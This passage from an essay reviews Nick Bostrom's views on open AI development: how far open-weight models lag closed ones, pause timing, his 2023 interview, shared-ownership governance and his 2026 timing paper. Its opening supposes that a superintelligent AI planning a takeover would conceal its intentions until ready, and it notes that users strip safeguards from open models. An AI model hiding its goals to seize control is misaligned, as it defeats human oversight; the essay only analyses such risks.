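Misuse dominates the dispute, but it may not be a greater danger than an AI takeover. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, expects governments to act after the first serious attacks by criminals, so he thinks society can wait until then to respond. By contrast, a superintelligent AI that planned a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready. Alexander sees bioterrorism as a possible and troubling exception to his view of misuse. Attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that AI might go from doubling the effect of an attack to multiplying it a thousandfold before anyone tried one.

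Bostrom had already covered that exception with his microorganism example, in which attack is much easier than defence, and had placed it among the long-term dangers. His near-term analysis holds up less well, because he gave little thought to a stage at which AI is far from superintelligent but already useful to attackers and free to download.

### Has the race tightened?

Bostrom expected openness to shrink the gap between the leader and the rest. Researchers can estimate that gap for open-weight models from how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index of general benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which is separate from its general one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own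 tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving the models 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks. Eight of them are private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the questions.

| Source | Subject | Lag behind closed models |
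|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones make open models look better than they are. The testers agree fairly well on cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with a closed model from February 2026, and AISI found the same on its own short tasks.

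The general lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four the following May. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 days. R1's lag is the longest of those four, but *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at its smallest around R1's release, so even the direction of change depends on the choice of benchmarks. The evidence of narrowing is better in cybersecurity, where AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed ones made in April 2026.

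So the followers have kept up with a fast-moving leader without steadily gaining on it. A lead of a few months is still the kind that worried Bostrom. His example was a final piece of control work that takes six months. If the leader paused for that long and a follower 93 days behind kept working at the same pace, the follower would catch up about halfway through.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a shorter wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under the legislation he outlined, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one. One wait would use up 65 to 97 percent of a 93-day lead, and a second would put the follower in front unless the leader had regained ground in between. The lag in the cybersecurity figures is four to seven months, so the leader could wait 90 days and still be at least a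 month ahead, but a six-month pause would use up nearly all of even the longest lead.

A law would hold back every lab it covered, so the leader would not lose ground to those rivals. What matters then is how far behind the developers outside the law's reach are. For an American law, these include the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison.

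These calculations are only suggestive, because labs have stronger models than the ones they release and the true lead may be longer or shorter than the public one. Moonshot, for instance, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own interface on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November. As a competitor, Moonshot was therefore 12 days closer to the leader than the 64-day lag suggests.

A lag also doesn't measure how long a follower would need to overtake the leader. Followers can copy what the leader has shown to work and train on its models' outputs. Both help them match the leader a few months later at a level they might not have reached first. If the leader stopped, they would soon have nothing new to copy and might slow down. But a follower whose models had become good at AI research might speed up.

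Even if every open-weight model disappeared, the leader would still face close competition from closed rivals. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives that model's score on Artificial Analysis's general index as 55. When it appeared, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each. Three companies that keep their best models closed were thus within five points of one another. This weakens the premise that openness is what would deprive the leader of time to pause, at least where openness means releasing weights. Openness about science may have done more to bring these companies level. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. The measured lags can't separate the effect of publishing research from the effect of releasing weights.

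### Returns on investment and scarce computing power

Open weights might also slow AI development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a July 2026 post quoted by Krywko that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The economic worry, which comes from Schumpeter, is that a lab that spends billions on training may not earn the money back if someone else soon gives away a model nearly as good. The price differences are large enough to take this worry seriously. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Opus models, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far.

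If open weights do cut returns this much, they weaken Bostrom's premise that voluntary openness makes AI advance faster. His worry about the race would remain, because lower profits would hurt the lab that pays for new advances more than the labs that copy them, which could narrow the gap between them. Investment was still continuing in late 2026, however. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

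Scarce computing power, by contrast, could protect the leader. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. This supports Bostrom's expectation that hardware would matter more as knowledge spread. A large enough hardware advantage for one developer would undercut his racing argument. Yet Chinese developers, with about a seventh of the American total, were only about three months behind on Raschka's general measure. So far the shortage has not kept followers far behind, though national totals don't show how much computing power any one lab can use.

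The leading closed labs may later pull away from open-weight developers. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert wrote that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Closed labs may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, which a developer doesn't automatically receive when its model runs on other people's machines. If revenue and feedback compound, the resulting lead could give the closed labs time to pause, unless they use it to race each other.

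## Has Bostrom changed his mind since?

Most of what Bostrom has said about AI since 2017 concerns its risks and benefits in general, and very little concerns open-weight models. In September 2018 he discussed the openness paper on TWIML's machine-learning podcast, in the episode *Anticipating Superintelligence with Nick Bostrom*. According to TWIML's notes, the conversation covered the advantages and disadvantages of open and closed development for both nations and research organisations.

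*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what happens if a technology lets small groups cause mass destruction, a danger the openness paper had only touched on with its example of a cheap and devastating microorganism. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, an image he discussed with the host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024). A white ball is a technology that helps, a grey one does both good and harm, and a black one ends civilisation. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet. Bostrom thought that a civilisation that drew one would probably need far stronger policing and global governance to survive. To show what that might involve, he imagined a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck that constantly uploads everything its wearer hears and does.

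He told Clearer Thinking that he had chosen the name to emphasise how Orwellian the device was, and that people had wrongly accused him of advocating it. His gut sympathy was with individuals who resist the state, but he was closer to agnostic about what would make the future go best.

The hypothesis bears on openness because, if the black ball is an idea or a file, one release gives it to everyone. But this counts against releasing a particular model only if that model would let a small group do enormous damage, and the 2019 argument can't be used to identify such models.

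### The 2023 interview

On 10 November 2023 the British online magazine UnHerd published a video interview with Bostrom, who discussed the open-source debate about twelve minutes in. According to the timestamped notes in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (2023), Bostrom noted that any safeguards in open-source models will be removed. UnHerd's edited transcript leaves this out. As Mowshowitz relayed it, the remark is a prediction about what users will do, not a recommendation for or against releasing such models.

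Elsewhere in the interview, Bostrom said he hoped companies would test new systems before deployment to check that they don't help people make biological weapons or commit cybercrime. He gave the example of OpenAI, which had GPT-4 for around half a year before releasing it and spent some of that time on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If users will strip out an open model's safeguards, testing it with them on reveals little about what people will be able to do with it. Together, the two remarks suggest that open models need stricter testing than closed ones, though Bostrom didn't draw that conclusion in the transcript.

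The interview became known for Bostrom's comment that he had started "slightly worrying" in the past year or so that society might become too concerned about the risks and end up in a "permafrost", where nobody ever develops advanced AI. He thought this was unlikely, but less unlikely than it had been a year earlier. He reasoned that if attitudes kept changing as fast as they had that year, the result would be something like a permanent ban. He still wanted slightly more concern than there was, but he wanted the increase to stop at the right level.

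One reason he gave was the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology, then superintelligence, humanity has to survive all three. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, he thought it would handle the risks from the other two. To use an invented figure, if each carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity would face a total risk of 27 percent if it met all three, and 10 percent if AI came first. The advantage disappears if hurrying raises the risk from AI above 27 percent. Bostrom acknowledged that people need time to prepare for AI, which complicates the argument.

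The openness paper had already made this argument, counting protection from engineered diseases among the benefits of an earlier superintelligence. The worry that fear might prevent AI altogether was new.

### Had he recanted?

Jordan Chase-Young posted a long extract from the video on Twitter, saying that Bostrom "regrets focusing on AI risk". The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post with the text "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". According to Mowshowitz, the investor Peter Thiel had repeatedly called Bostrom the Antichrist.

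Chase-Young had some basis for this. The interviewer, Florence Read, asked Bostrom whether he regretted the focus on risk, and he answered "Yeah". But his explanation doesn't sound much like regret. He said that for decades about 10,000 people had been building AI while "like five or something" thought about how to control it. He added that now that others recognised the problem, there was perhaps less need to add to the concern. He then repeated that AI was more dangerous than most people had realised. UnHerd's edited transcript omits the question about regret, so anyone who read only that version would have missed the main evidence for a recantation.

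Mowshowitz called Chase-Young's summary "highly misleading" because roughly the first four-fifths of the interview was mostly warnings about existential risk, and most people who shared Bostrom's concern already agreed that never building advanced AI would be a tragedy. He was confused by Bostrom's regret, since Bostrom's other statements implied that raising the alarm had been right. Still, he saw a substantial shift in emphasis from an old question-and-answer session, where Bostrom answered "not any time soon" when asked whether to build advanced AI.

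Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, also denied that people like him wanted humanity never to build AI. The institute's leaders thought that never building it would lose nearly all of the future's value. But Bensinger thought Bostrom was wrong about the balance of risks. In his view, underreaction was far more likely than overreaction, and far more harmful.

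Mowshowitz suspected he and Bostrom disagreed mainly about how much alarm it takes to get proper precautions. A little too much fear could produce a lasting ban if governments can stop AI fairly easily, but even a great deal of fear may produce only modest safeguards if stopping it is extremely hard. Mowshowitz put the chance of an indefinite halt between 1 and 10 percent, assuming AI isn't too hard to build and civilisation holds together for a few decades. He also doubted that a ban driven by fear would last as long as Bostrom worried it might.

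Bostrom had changed his estimate of one danger without withdrawing his warnings about another. Chase-Young's reading is correct only if Bostrom thought the alarm was excessive, but Bostrom said he wanted more alarm.

### What he said in 2024

The question came up again in 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute closed that April, shortly after Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what would give life meaning if AI could do everything people now need to do. Nonzero (2024), Robert Wright's podcast, listed "Has Nick flipped on AI doom?" among the topics of its July interview. Another show titled its episode *AI's Doomsday Philosopher Says Maybe It'll All Be Totally Fine*.

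In August, Greenberg asked Bostrom on Clearer Thinking whether models like ChatGPT had changed his views or whether he stood by *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on how AI could become uncontrollable. Bostrom said that, in broad brushstrokes, the book had "held up really well, and I haven't changed my mind", although he could now see more of the detail. He was a bit surprised by how human-like current systems were, to the point that a pep talk could improve their answers. Greenberg hadn't asked about the openness paper, and Bostrom's answer covers only the control problem and the danger of superintelligence.

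He also still divided the subject in much the same way. In 2016 he had written of a control problem and a political problem. He now spoke of an alignment problem, which he expected people good at mathematics and computer science to solve, and a governance problem, which included keeping people from using well-controlled AI for war, oppression and other harm. He added a third problem, how to treat digital minds that might matter morally. The openness paper had discussed this only as one danger of a divided world. He noted that solving the alignment problem in time might also require regulation and oversight.

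Greenberg then asked how likely humanity was to draw a black ball. Bostrom gave no probability, but because he expected superintelligence fairly soon, he thought a black ball would probably come from something that "intermediate levels of AI" made possible, perhaps a tool for designing biological weapons. He also suggested uses of AI for surveillance or automated propaganda that upset the way societies work.

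This partly fills the gap in the openness paper's near-term analysis. In 2016 he expected near-term AI to resemble earlier technology, but by 2024 he could imagine it destroying the world before superintelligence arrived. If he still holds that view, his old near-term case for openness needs an exception for models with dangerous biological abilities. But he did not discuss whether such a model would be open or closed, and a closed one could do the same damage if its safeguards failed or someone stole it.

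### Sharing ownership instead of code

In July 2025 Bostrom proposed a different way to spread the benefits of AI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggested letting one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The arrangement has five elements:

- Investors from many countries can own shares in the companies.
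- Safeguards reduce the risk that a government simply seizes them.
- The companies adopt stronger corporate governance.
- They work under a government's rules for responsible AI development, or in partnership with it.
- International agreements add whatever further measures are desirable and feasible.

*Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that both individuals and foreign governments could invest, and calls the plan OGI-1 if it has one company and OGI-N if it has N. Bostrom thinks the plan is robust mainly because property rights are familiar and well tested, while a newly designed institution would not be. In a preface for the forum LessWrong, he described the model as "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo roughly approximates. He said he was offering it for comparison with other plans, not out of great conviction.

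The word "open" here refers to who may invest. A company could follow the whole plan and publish no code, research or weights. Yet the plan serves a purpose Bostrom once hoped openness might serve, assuring rivals that they would benefit even if they lost the race. The openness paper had suggested cross-holdings of stock, and in the UnHerd interview he had argued that everyone should get a share of the gains from superintelligence because everyone will bear some of the risk.

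In the 2013 racing model, shared ownership could lower the risk of disaster by reducing enmity between teams. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If owning shares in each other halves the teams' enmity, the leader's safety level doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. Publishing code can also reduce enmity, but it probably shrinks the lead too, which selling shares need not do.

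The proposal works only if the people who decide how fast to go care about the shareholders' wider interests. Managers may want to win regardless, and a hostile government may not trust a foreign court to honour its shares. People without savings would get little directly. A version with several companies could also leave the race between them as close as it is now.

### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to a trade-off he had sketched in the openness paper. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and asked when to develop it if only the interests of people alive now count. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AGI would kill everyone no matter who built it. Bostrom replied that one could just as well argue that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", as quoted by Anthropic co-founder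 Jack Clark (2026) in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*.

A much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows the force of this. Suppose a person can expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,000 with it (invented figures), and p is the chance that it kills everyone at once. If only length of life counts, building it immediately beats never building it whenever

(1 − p) × 1,000 > 40

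which is true for any p below 96 percent.

Some of Bostrom's models discount the future, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes, and some treat each additional year of healthy life as worth less than the one before. Both changes generally make a very long life less valuable and the gamble less attractive. The models also allow for a better quality of life after superintelligence, which favours the gamble, and for progress in safety, which favours waiting. Bostrom found that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people made the best waiting time even shorter, presumably because many of them have little time left.

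Even if gambling on superintelligence is better than never building it, it may be better to wait than to build it today. Suppose p is 20 percent and about 1 percent of people die each year. A year's delay then lowers the average person's chance of living to see a good outcome by about 0.8 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile only if safety work lowers p by more than 0.8 points in that year. If research before the system exists lowers p by only half a point a year, delay at that stage does more harm than good. But if testing the finished system would then lower p by ten points in six months, a six-month pause to test it is well worthwhile.

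The pattern matches Bostrom's main result, that for many settings of his models, the best strategy was to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he found abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom had limited its claims. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had meant to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective too, but left that out because the text was already so long. He emphasised that anyone who wanted to know the best timeline overall would have to consider factors he had omitted. In a reply among the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone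 who appears to be Bostrom went further, saying he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was the correct one, or the one to endorse all things considered.

These limits greatly affect the result. By an impersonal standard, the deaths of people now alive no longer determine how much is lost by delay, and the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys civilisation first. If the chance of that were 0.1 percent a year (again an invented figure), a year's delay would be worthwhile for any safety work that lowered p by more than about 0.08 percentage points, a tenth of the earlier threshold. Haggstrom's complaint is still a reasonable criticism of the paper's likely influence, because a hurried reader will find a detailed case for speed and only a short warning that half the analysis is missing.

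### Position and emphasis

Bostrom has been most clearly consistent in his worry about whether AI developers will be able to pause. A brief pause before deployment requires a leader far enough ahead to stop, and he feared openness would take away that lead. In 2016 he thought a closer race looked more attractive if one counted mainly the interests of people alive now. Ten years later, he found in the timing paper that these people, too, would often gain from such a pause.

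Bostrom has since written more about people alive now. *Superintelligence* closed by naming the reduction of existential risk as our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", and he leaves that perspective out of the 2026 paper. But he had already used both the impersonal and person-affecting standards in the openness paper, and he didn't claim in 2026 that the person-affecting one was right. He changed which question he worked out in detail. It would be a change of position if he said that the interests of existing people should settle the matter.

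Bostrom's concern about misuse became more specific between 2016 and 2024, when he named a bioweapon-design tool as a likely way for the world to end. The evidence that he worries more about open models in particular is much weaker, consisting only of his 2023 remark about safeguards, which Mowshowitz reported in a single line. Someone who believes that remark could oppose releasing the most capable models, or could favour releasing them after tests with the safeguards removed. His silence on open weights elsewhere supports neither view.

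A shorter timeline may matter more for openness than any of these shifts. Bostrom's case for publishing freely was strongest while superintelligence was far off. In 2023 he saw no obvious barrier that would necessarily keep AI systems from reaching superintelligence within a year or two, though he didn't call this the most likely outcome. In 2024 he called AI timelines "fairly short". Given these timelines, someone who accepted every argument in the openness paper could have favoured openness in 2016 and opposed some of it by 2024.
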